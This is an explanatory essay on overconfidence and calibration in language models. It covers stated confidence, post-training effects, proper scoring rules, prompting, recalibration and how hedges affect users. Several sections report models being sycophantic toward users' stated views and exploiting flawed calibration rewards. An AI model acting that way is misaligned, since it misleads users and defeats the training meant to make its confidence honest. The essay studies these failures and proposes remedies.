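People are overconfident too, but often less so than models. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both on newly generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that the models were unlikely to have seen before. People answered 66% of them correctly and thought they had got 70% right. Five models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o1, overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. The models' average confidence was similar even though their accuracy differed widely.

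The models' stated confidence was least reliable when it was below 100%, and contested claims call for confidence well below that. When the three most accurate models stated 100%, they were right 80% to 86% of the time, much like people, who were right 81% of the time. But for GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for each 10-point drop in confidence, so when they stated 90% they were right roughly 55% to 61% of the time. For people, accuracy fell by only about 5 points.

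This overconfidence also affects users. Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 6 or 7 points but raised their confidence more. Their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, grew by another 4, or by almost 8 if they also saw the model's stated confidence.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared people with four chatbots on tasks that included trivia, predicting American football results and identifying sketches. Both groups tended to overestimate beforehand how well they would do. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel), the university's account of the study, reports that only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an early report of the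 same project, found ChatGPT well calibrated on the football predictions, so the problem does not appear on every task.

Question difficulty explains much of the variation in overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models. Their average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Most were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on logic puzzles. People show the same pattern, and it may be partly a statistical artefact. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it will be too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of three older models responded even less to difficulty than people's does. GPT-4o's calibration error was 3 points on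 high school biology, where it was right 95% of the time, and 49 points on expert chemistry, where it was right 35%.

Michael and colleagues also asked models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. As with whether a study will replicate, nobody could be sure of the answer. On the hardest version, models estimated a 34% chance of being right when the true chance was under 10%. But the five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did well overall. Their average confidence was 53.5%, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right. For the other six models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. Overconfidence is therefore not inevitable, at least where the probabilities come from published life tables, which have no equivalent for replications.

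### What changes after pretraining

Developers release some open models in versions from both before and after post-training, so researchers can measure its effects. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six such pairs on multiple-choice exam questions. After post-training, with questions in the usual chat format, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but the expected calibration error of the token probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.22. That increase ranged from 0.05 for the larger Llama model to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma.

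When the models had to state a percentage for each answer option, the average error was already 0.39 before post-training and rose to 0.61 afterwards. So the base models' good calibration did not extend to the percentages they stated.

The chat format accounted for a small part of the overconfidence. Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 18 points for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "high", though for the larger Llama model it was under 3 points on both measures.

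Training a model to maximize reward can distort its token probabilities. Suppose a base model says in 60% of its replies that fact-checks backfire and in 40% that they don't. If the first reply earns even a slightly higher reward, the policy with the highest average reward gives that reply every time. The original 60% carried some information about the training text, but the new 100% reflects only which reply scored better. Developers often penalize the model for moving far from its original version, which slows this drift but doesn't remove the incentive.

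### Raters who prefer confident and agreeable answers

In one common form of post-training, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, the assistant will learn to sound sure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the bias could have come from something other than the raters.

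Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training on human feedback can increase sycophancy, so that a model adjusts its confidence to suit the user. The shifts described in the previous section are consistent with this, but most of the tests there compared finished models, so they could not isolate the training that caused the shifts.

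An April 2026 experiment isolated how sycophancy training affects calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, penalised it for contradicting them, and added a bonus for confident wording. Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse. The expected calibration error on 1,000 exam questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38).

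The experiment is only weak evidence that sycophancy is harmless, though. Training was brief, and Sahoo notes that before it the model had tended to correct the planted answers. The calibration test used ordinary exam questions and token probabilities, so it could not detect overconfidence that appeared only when a user expressed an opinion, or only in the model's wording.

### Grading that gives no credit for doubt

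Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score "I don't know" below a flawed answer. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, however small p is. If a benchmark marked "fact-checks backfire" as false and its grader required a plain "false", a model that replied "probably not, but the evidence is mixed" would also get no credit.

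Developers use these scores to choose between models, so the incentive can influence training even when the benchmark questions are not part of it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the incentive by comparing two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet its accuracy score was slightly lower.

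Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and abstaining costs nothing, answering pays on average only when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. A penalty of 3 points, for example, makes it worth answering only above 75% confidence. They told four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how the scoring worked. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

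Developers' guidance can leave open how confident a model should be before it answers. OpenAI's published guidance, as Kalai and colleagues described it in April 2026, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This discourages reckless guessing but doesn't assign the outcomes numerical values. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, abstaining could be worth 0.05 or 0.95, so a model could follow the ranking while answering at 10% confidence or while refusing at 90%.

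The benchmark argument describes an incentive but doesn't measure how much overconfidence it causes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Afterwards, 63% of its answers were correct, and its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy would get the same scores if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. This was also true on subjects outside its training, where 54% of its answers were correct and both scores were 0.46.

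### Repetition in the training text

A third possible cause is that training text repeats famous findings more often than their failed replications. A striking experiment may appear in textbooks, talks and news stories for decades, while its failed replication appears in one journal article and a few blog posts. A model trained to predict text would then learn the finding better than the doubts about it.

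This is a hypothesis, although it fits some of what researchers know about pretraining. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a calibrated base model's error rate on arbitrary facts will be about equal to the fraction of those facts that appear only once in its training data. Models rarely make mistakes about facts that the data repeats often. The outcome of an obscure replication is closer to a fact that appears once, while the original claim may be closer to one that is repeated often.

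Models rejected most popular psychology myths despite how widespread they are, which is evidence against the repetition hypothesis. Perhaps this is because debunkings are common too, or because post-training corrects well-known misconceptions. Repetition also can't explain overconfidence about a finding that appears in a single paper and nobody has retested. To test the hypothesis, researchers could train small models on invented findings, vary how often the text mentions each finding and its failed replication, and then ask the models how probable each finding is. If repetition raises confidence, the models should be more confident in findings mentioned more often, even when the text describes the same evidence.

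The remedy depends on which of these causes is responsible. A reward can teach a model to report what it has learned with the right confidence, but is less likely to teach it a replication result it never learned.

### Why a Brier reward makes honesty pay

Suppose a model believes that a claim has probability p of being true and states probability q. The Brier score charges (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false, so the expected loss is

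p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the stated probability. The first is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so expected loss is lowest when the stated probability matches the model's actual belief.

Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and some reasonable-looking rules lack it. If the loss were the absolute difference between q and the outcome, the expected loss would be p + q(1 − 2p). For any belief above 50%, this is lowest at q = 1, so a model with a belief of 55% would minimize its expected loss by stating 100%.

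A Brier reward has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. It can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and suffer no loss. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding a point for being correct:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its actual probability.

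The logarithmic score is also proper, but it punishes confident errors without limit. If a model's best answer has a 55% chance of being right, the correctness point plus the logarithmic score gives it −0.14 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence earns about zero. An honest answer scores better only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models trained with such flawed rewards exploited them on some questions. They also worked out which rewards can't be exploited this way. Some of these punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained with them tended to err toward underconfidence.

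They show that the reward Damani and colleagues used is exactly the average of Kalai and colleagues' penalised tests over all thresholds t, with weight 2(1 − t). Training with this reward is like preparing a model for every penalty at once.

Forecasts of replication avoid the loophole. If the question names the finding and the criterion for replication, the model doesn't choose an answer and only states a probability, so the Brier score alone is enough.

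### How well calibration rewards work

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from many questions so that the evidence would sometimes not justify a confident answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

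| Training | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and it improved resolution. The chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 69% on the same subject and 68% on others.

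Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a percentage reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The calibration-trained model had an error of only 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. If 55% of a set of findings replicated, a model whose confidence averaged 76% would have an error of at least 0.21, the figure in the last column. Training on mathematics problems gave similar results. The error on mathematics fell from 0.26 to 0.10, but on other subjects it was still 0.25, down from 0.49. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so a user could hear in one conversation that fact-checks probably backfire and in another that they probably don't.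 None of the datasets included claims about research findings, and the improvement may transfer better or worse in larger models.

Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce probabilities the model actually states. It samples several replies to a question, compares their rewards and makes the better ones more likely. If every reply states 90% or 95%, training can't reinforce an answer of 55%, even if 55% would have scored better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the method. It could matter a lot for contested claims if models rarely state middling probabilities before this training.

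An alternative is supervised training, which *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used to restore the calibration of a small Qwen model after reinforcement learning had worsened it. The paper fine-tuned the model on worked answers and on judgements of whether answers were correct. This training raises the probability the model gives to each example's label, so if 55% of similar answers are labelled "correct", the loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 55%.

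Users mostly read sentences, and it is harder to train models to write calibrated prose than to give calibrated percentages, because someone has to decide how much confidence a sentence expresses. Damani and colleagues describe an approach by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in which a listener model infers how confident a reply sounds and the speaker's reward depends on that inference. Tan and colleagues report that this approach encouraged models to abstain when unsure. But a model trained this way learns how the listener model interprets "probably", and human readers may interpret it differently. Tan and colleagues also describe a method that attaches a confidence score to each sentence of a long answer and evaluates that score by whether the sentence is factually correct. In an answer about nudges, this could separate "reminders have a small effect", which deserves high confidence,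 from "the effect lasts for years", which may not.

### Too few replications to train on

The obvious next step would be to apply a Brier reward to replication outcomes, but only several hundred exist, compared with the 20,000 questions that Damani and colleagues used. Each outcome is also a noisy signal, because a finding with a 70% chance of replicating still has a 30% chance of failing.

With so few examples, a model can memorise which findings replicated. It then minimises its training loss by stating 100% for those and 0% for the rest, which is the opposite of the caution the training was meant to teach. The proof that a model does best by stating honest probabilities assumes unlimited examples from the same population. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that limited data and a change of subject can both break this guarantee, so developers have to check calibration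 on examples they kept out of training.

That check also uses up scarce outcomes, because those kept for testing can't be used for training. Even if researchers set aside 400 findings and sorted them into ten equal groups by stated confidence, the replication rate in each group would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

The outcomes also depend on the criterion for success. A proper scoring rule rewards a model for accurate probabilities of whichever event is scored, so a model trained on SCORE's results would learn the success rate under whichever of the thirteen criteria its developers chose. Training on all thirteen would not solve the shortage of data, because scoring the same papers thirteen ways adds much less information than scoring thirteen times as many papers.

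A few hundred outcomes can still be useful, as they probably were in the second round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge. A more promising plan may be to train a model first on plentiful outcomes, such as the results of newly published trials, and to use replications only for a final adjustment with very few parameters. Calibration learned from new trials may not carry over to old, contested findings. The table above shows only partial transfer, which is a reason to test the plan before relying on it.

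## Which prompts and procedures produce well-hedged answers?

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change how they ask a question and what evidence the model sees. Some evidence from other tasks supports several methods, but no one appears to have tested any of them by scoring a model's answers about contested social science findings against replications.

### What a well-hedged answer contains

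A well-hedged answer about an effect gives its direction, its likely size, the conditions in which researchers found it and the quality of the evidence. It also gives a probability for a defined event, such as the result of a particular kind of study, and says what new evidence would change the answer. Each hedge limits a specific claim. For example, someone who writes "Reminder letters work, but only by a point or two in US government trials" is confident about the direction and cautious about the size and setting.

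Blanket hedging adds the same caution to every answer. "The evidence is mixed and more research is needed" could follow almost any question about human behaviour. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) proposes a useful test for measures of uncertainty. They should stay the same when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning, and change when the evidence changes. A blanket hedge is unaffected by rewording, but it fails the test because it also stays the same when the evidence changes.

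The hedges that models add without prompting are only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and their unhedged answers 40% of the time. Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

### Asking neutrally

A user can ask "Do fact-checks make people believe a false claim more, less or neither?" before saying what they think. The model's first answer then can't defer to their view, because the prompt doesn't contain it. If they have reasons for the view, they can add them afterwards and see whether the probability changes. This order may also make the model less likely to switch its answer. In the experiments described earlier, Gemma switched less often when its own first answer was visible.

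In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how wording affects sycophancy in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and reworded each as statements, beliefs and convictions. Two models graded the replies for agreement, flattery and other signs of sycophancy. Scores were near zero for questions and 24 percentage points higher for the other wordings, and they rose as the user sounded more certain.

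Models were less sycophantic when they turned a user's statement into a question before answering than when they were told not to be sycophantic. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that telling models not to be sycophantic is unreliable and makes some of them worse. The rewriting worked best when a separate model did it and passed on only the question. Developers could build this step into a chatbot, and users can do it themselves.

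Some of these questions concerned human behaviour, so of all the tests of any method, this one comes closest to contested social science claims. But the graders scored agreement, not accuracy, and a neutral question may get a non-answer. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt was written like a message from a friend. Neutral wording reduced this to 5%, but the model then declined to endorse either side.

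### Defining the outcome

The question "Do fact-checks backfire?" doesn't specify who reads the fact-check or what counts as backfire, so the model has to decide. A user could instead ask for the probability that a preregistered study of at least 2,000 American adults would find that reading a fact-check increases average belief in a false political claim. Someone could later score the model's answer against the result of such a study.

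When a question leaves out a definition, models rarely supply it. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that didn't specify what they referred to. When models tried to answer these, they stated an assumption or noted the missing information only 6% of the time, and 52% of the answers were wrong.

Defining the outcome makes a probability meaningful, but no one appears to have shown that it makes probabilities about social science claims more accurate. Asking for a number may also make a model easier to talk out of its answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found this effect in 12 of 18 pairings of model and dataset when models had to give confidence scores with their answers. A user who plans to argue with the model should therefore note its probability before starting.

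### Starting rates and contrary evidence

Forecasters often start with the base rate, which is how often similar things happen, and then adjust for the details. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing forecasting models, includes this as an instruction so that "a vivid but unrepresentative story" doesn't dominate. For an unfamiliar positive finding from a prominent journal, the base rate would be about 50%, and the original p-value would then raise or lower the estimate. The user should supply the base rate in the prompt, because a model told only to "consider the base rate" may pick a bad one. Base rates matter much less for the backfire effect, because large studies have tested it directly.

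Another method is to ask the model for the strongest evidence against an answer before asking for a probability. A model's next words depend on the text so far, so a long argument for one side may push its stated probability toward that side. Having the model also write the opposing case could offset this.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 additions to a plain request for a probability, including both of these ideas. Four models from 2024 answered 100 questions about events such as elections, prices and the weather, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. The table shows how some of the additions changed the Brier score; negative numbers are improvements.

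| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reason in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Imagine that the forecast failed | −0.008 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

After correction for the number of prompts tested, none of the improvements was distinguishable from chance, but the harm from the Bayesian prompt was. Forecasts made with that prompt were an average of 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request, though the prompt apparently gave the models no better grounds for confidence. A second study combined several techniques and added two reasoning models, but again no prompt reliably helped. Newer models may respond differently, and nobody has run this test on replications.

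Contrary arguments had a clearer effect in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025). Models estimated their chance of winning as a debate went on, and their estimates usually rose by 10 or 11 percentage points, but by only 3, from 67% to 70%, when the prompt told them to consider why the opponent could win. An average of 70% is still too high, because only one side can win and so the two sides' chances must average 50%.

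Asking for contrary evidence may add undue doubt to a well-supported claim, because a model can nearly always find such evidence. A user can reduce this risk by also asking how large the opposing studies were and whether anyone has repeated them. For the backfire effect, the reply should show that much of the opposing evidence comes from 33 conservative students.

### Sampling several answers

A user can ask the same question in several new conversations and average the probabilities. This removes random variation but leaves any error that the answers share. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* measured this variation for forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed, and found that repeated runs typically moved a forecast by about 2 percentage points. Removing it improves the Brier score by at most about 0.02², or 0.0004.

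DeepSeek was the exception, because its answers jumped between 0 and 100 on about a fifth of the trials that it forecast repeatedly. If half of the replies are 0 and half are 100, a single reply has an expected Brier score of 0.5, while their average, 50%, scores 0.25. Two or three repeats are therefore worth running to check for instability. Combining models is not always better than using the best one. The average of four models' forecasts ranked the trials less accurately than Claude Opus 5.5 did alone.

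The share of a model's repeated answers that agree is not a reliable probability that the answer is right. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models rate texts on qualities such as politeness and hate speech, then compared the ratings with people's. They estimated a model's confidence that its rating was close to the human one either by asking the model or by counting how many of its repeated ratings fell close together. Repetition was worse calibrated than stated confidence in all four commercial models. For GPT-5-mini, the calibration error was 0.65 with repetition and 0.47 with stated confidence. The models were rating social science materials, though, not judging research findings.

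### Retrieving replications and meta-analyses

A model with web access can look up replications, meta-analyses, corrections and retractions instead of relying on memory. This should help most when the evidence has changed, as it did with the errata on the 2020 fact-checks.

A search by topic can return articles with the wrong population, comparison or outcome, so *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out meta-analyses, separates finding articles from selecting them. Klymko and Kushwaha (2025) point out in *VERIRAG* that ordinary retrieval also gives a weak or retracted study as much credibility as a rigorous replication across many laboratories. Their system checks each source against 11 criteria, gives more weight to better and more varied evidence, and requires more evidence for extraordinary claims. On four sets of scientific claims, mainly about health, it achieved F1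 scores of 0.53 to 0.65. These were 10 to 14 points higher than the next-best method's scores, but the system still made many errors.

Better evidence doesn't guarantee a better answer either. Some models tested in *META-RAG* (2025) selected higher-quality medical evidence but did not become more accurate. *META-RAG* attributes this to the evidence also being more controversial, so that it resembled the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

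No one appears to have tested whether retrieval improves calibration on social science claims. Until someone does, a sensible prompt would have the model look for large preregistered replications and for meta-analyses that correct for publication bias, and check for errata and retractions. The model should also report each study's sample, setting and main estimate so that the user can check them. A meta-analysis alone could mislead, as the dispute over the average effect of nudges shows.

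### Recalibrating on past outcomes

Researchers and developers who have a model's past probabilities and the outcomes can fit a formula that corrects new ones. A common choice, Platt scaling, works on log-odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing a moves every forecast up or down, and setting b below 1 pulls forecasts toward 50%. For example, a forecast of 90% has odds of 9. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, the new odds are the square root of 9, or 3, which gives a forecast of 75%.

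This adjustment cut DeepSeek's Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148 in the cancer-trial study. Claude's fell only from 0.101 to 0.091, because its probabilities needed less correction. Always forecasting the actual completion rate would have scored 0.185. Since the corrected forecasts had little calibration error left, the gap below 0.185 is roughly each model's resolution, or ability to tell the trials apart: about 0.04 for DeepSeek and 0.09 for Claude. The formula corrected DeepSeek's calibration but could not raise its resolution to Claude's level.

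Wang and colleagues also recalibrated their models' confidence, using 1,000 examples for each dataset. GPT-5-mini's calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.03, and its Brier score from 0.49 to 0.16. But the new scores clustered near the overall accuracy rate, which Wang and colleagues call a "resolution collapse". They prefer temperature scaling, which keeps the scores further apart.

Their own results give reason to doubt this preference, because temperature scaling gave GPT-5-mini a worse calibration error (0.26) and Brier score (0.25). Platt scaling with a positive b never changes the order of the forecasts, so it loses almost no information. If the scores bunch together afterwards, the original confidence probably carried little information about which ratings were right. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), rescaling seven sets of forecasts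 about biology experiments changed their resolution by at most 0.004, which supports this reading.

Neither the trial forecasts nor the text ratings test claims about human behaviour. A formula fitted on past outcomes also works only if new outcomes resemble them. Claude could give the exact registry number of 69% of the cancer trials, and all four models ranked trials less accurately when the outcomes became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended. A formula fitted on memorised outcomes would probably leave forecasts of new outcomes too confident.

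The same could happen with famous replications, so researchers should fit the formula on results published after the model's training data ended. Fitting the formula's two numbers takes far fewer outcomes than training a model.

### "Fact-checks just backfire, right?"

Ending a question with "right?" reveals which answer the user expects, and its effect depends on the model. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. On average, they endorsed an option 48% of the time after a neutral question, 41% when the user ended with "right?" and 68% with "maybe?". A model that pushes back on "Fact-checks just backfire, right?" might therefore still agree if the user sounded less sure. The models that resisted "right?" were generally newer, but 105 of the 106 agreed more when the user said they had already settled on the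 option. The decisions were matters of preference, however, so these patterns may not hold for factual claims.

A poor answer would be:

> Yes. When a fact-check challenges people's beliefs, they defend those beliefs and come to believe the falsehood even more strongly. Psychologists call this the backfire effect.

This answer agrees with the user and presents a real theory as an established result. Adding "probably" would not fix it, because the direction is wrong.

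An over-hedged answer would be:

> This is a complex question, and researchers disagree. Some studies have found a backfire effect, while others have found that fact-checks work. The result may depend on the person, the topic and the context, so it is difficult to draw firm conclusions.

Each sentence is defensible, but together they suggest that the two sides have similar support. The answer would fit a question about nudges or deep canvassing with almost no editing, so it contains little information about fact-checks. A reader who takes it to mean a 50% chance of backfire, when the right figure is 2%, has an expected Brier score of 0.25 instead of 0.02.

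A good answer would be:

> No, fact-checks usually make people believe the false claim less. In tests during the 2020 US election, they lowered belief by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The idea that they backfire comes largely from a small study published in 2010, and much larger studies since then have not found that effect. A large new study of US political fact-checks would have about a 2% chance of finding that they strengthen the false belief on average. There is better evidence for two related worries, that the correction's effect fades within weeks and that a fact-check rarely changes which candidate people support. Most of this evidence comes from American surveys that measured belief soon after people read the correction. Several large preregistered studies showing increased belief would change this answer.

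The answer opens with the direction, and that opening wouldn't change with the user's phrasing. The 2% applies to a defined event, so it is clear what it measures. The answer states the limits on time and votes as separate claims, and its firm denial of backfire doesn't make everything else sound equally certain. It also explains why the mistaken idea is common, which may help the user if they meet it again.

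Many users would want a shorter answer, such as "No, they usually reduce belief in the false claim, though the effect fades within weeks." This keeps the direction of the effect and the most useful caveat. The model could add the probability and the evidence if the user asked or had a decision to make.

### How readers interpret words and numbers

People interpret the same probability word very differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take such words to mean higher probabilities when the event is common or its consequences are severe. A warning that backfire is "possible" could therefore sound more alarming to a health agency than to someone arguing about films.

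*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five probability terms that people interpret consistently enough for standard scales: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". This standard of consistency is loose, since even "possible" meets it. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports an average interpretation of 72% for "likely" in one study and a middle range of 55% to 85% in another.

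Developers can use such data to choose a model's words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches confidence levels to phrases using a meta-analysis of how people interpret those phrases. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model rewrite an answer with hedges that fit a target confidence, although it relies on other language models, not people, to determine what the hedges mean. Both methods convey a probability more faithfully but can't correct an inaccurate probability.

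Numbers are more precise, but readers may not know what they refer to. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Stating which event the number refers to right next to it, as with the 2% above, avoids much of this confusion.

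An experiment with 5,151 American adults found that confidence labels, percentages and sources had only small effects on trust in a chatbot's answer. The effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. But the experiment paired high and low confidence with both correct and incorrect answers, so it could not test whether well-calibrated confidence helps people. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, so a model that gives its confidence only on request will rarely give it.

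### Do hedges reduce over-reliance?

Hedges help when they appear on incorrect answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces on a board that the participants couldn't see. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from correct ones. The researchers then added a precise description of each piece and hedged the placements they knew were wrong. With these changes, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

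A real model has to hedge without access to the correct answers. When the researchers assigned hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which barely distinguished right placements from wrong ones, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. Similarly, in an earlier experiment that Poelitz and colleagues cite, phrases such as "I'm not sure" led people to accept fewer answers but did not make their decisions more accurate. A hedge is useful to a reader only if the model has some resolution, meaning that its uncertainty tends to be higher when it is wrong.

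The way a system displays uncertainty also affects how people use its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty about a whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own conclusions, while marking it token by token made them agree with the AI more often. A third, more structured display made people check less themselves, perhaps because it looked as if the AI had already done the checking.

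Having AI advice available can also make people less willing to admit doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, always with the option to decline. In the first experiment, people without AI advice declined 36% of the time, while those who could ask for it declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

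The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. Without money at stake, people with access to the AI got 9% of the answers right, compared with 28% for people without it, so some must have abandoned correct answers they would otherwise have given. Where the researchers measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without. Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but those with access still declined to answer no more than 8% of the time. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

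The experiments don't show what happens when the AI is usually right, in which case people might have good reason to defer to it. They also didn't vary whether the advice expressed doubt, so we don't know whether advice like "nobody has tested this properly" would leave more people willing to say they don't know. This gap matters for contested claims, where admitting ignorance is sometimes the best response.

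### The cost of too much hedging

An unnecessary hedge can lead to the same bad decision as overconfidence. Suppose a newsroom values a fact-check that works at 1 and counts one that backfires as a loss of 2. It should publish if the chance of backfire is below one third. If the chance is 2%, publishing has an expected value of 0.98 − 0.04 = 0.94. An editor who reads the over-hedged answer as a 50% chance of backfire will decide not to publish, as will one who believes the poor answer, and both will lose that expected value.

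For an unfamiliar finding with no replications, however, a probability near 50% may be accurate, and a confident answer in either direction could do harm. Hedging should therefore vary from claim to claim. If a model says "the evidence is mixed" about both the backfire effect and an untested finding, its users can't tell which they can safely act on.
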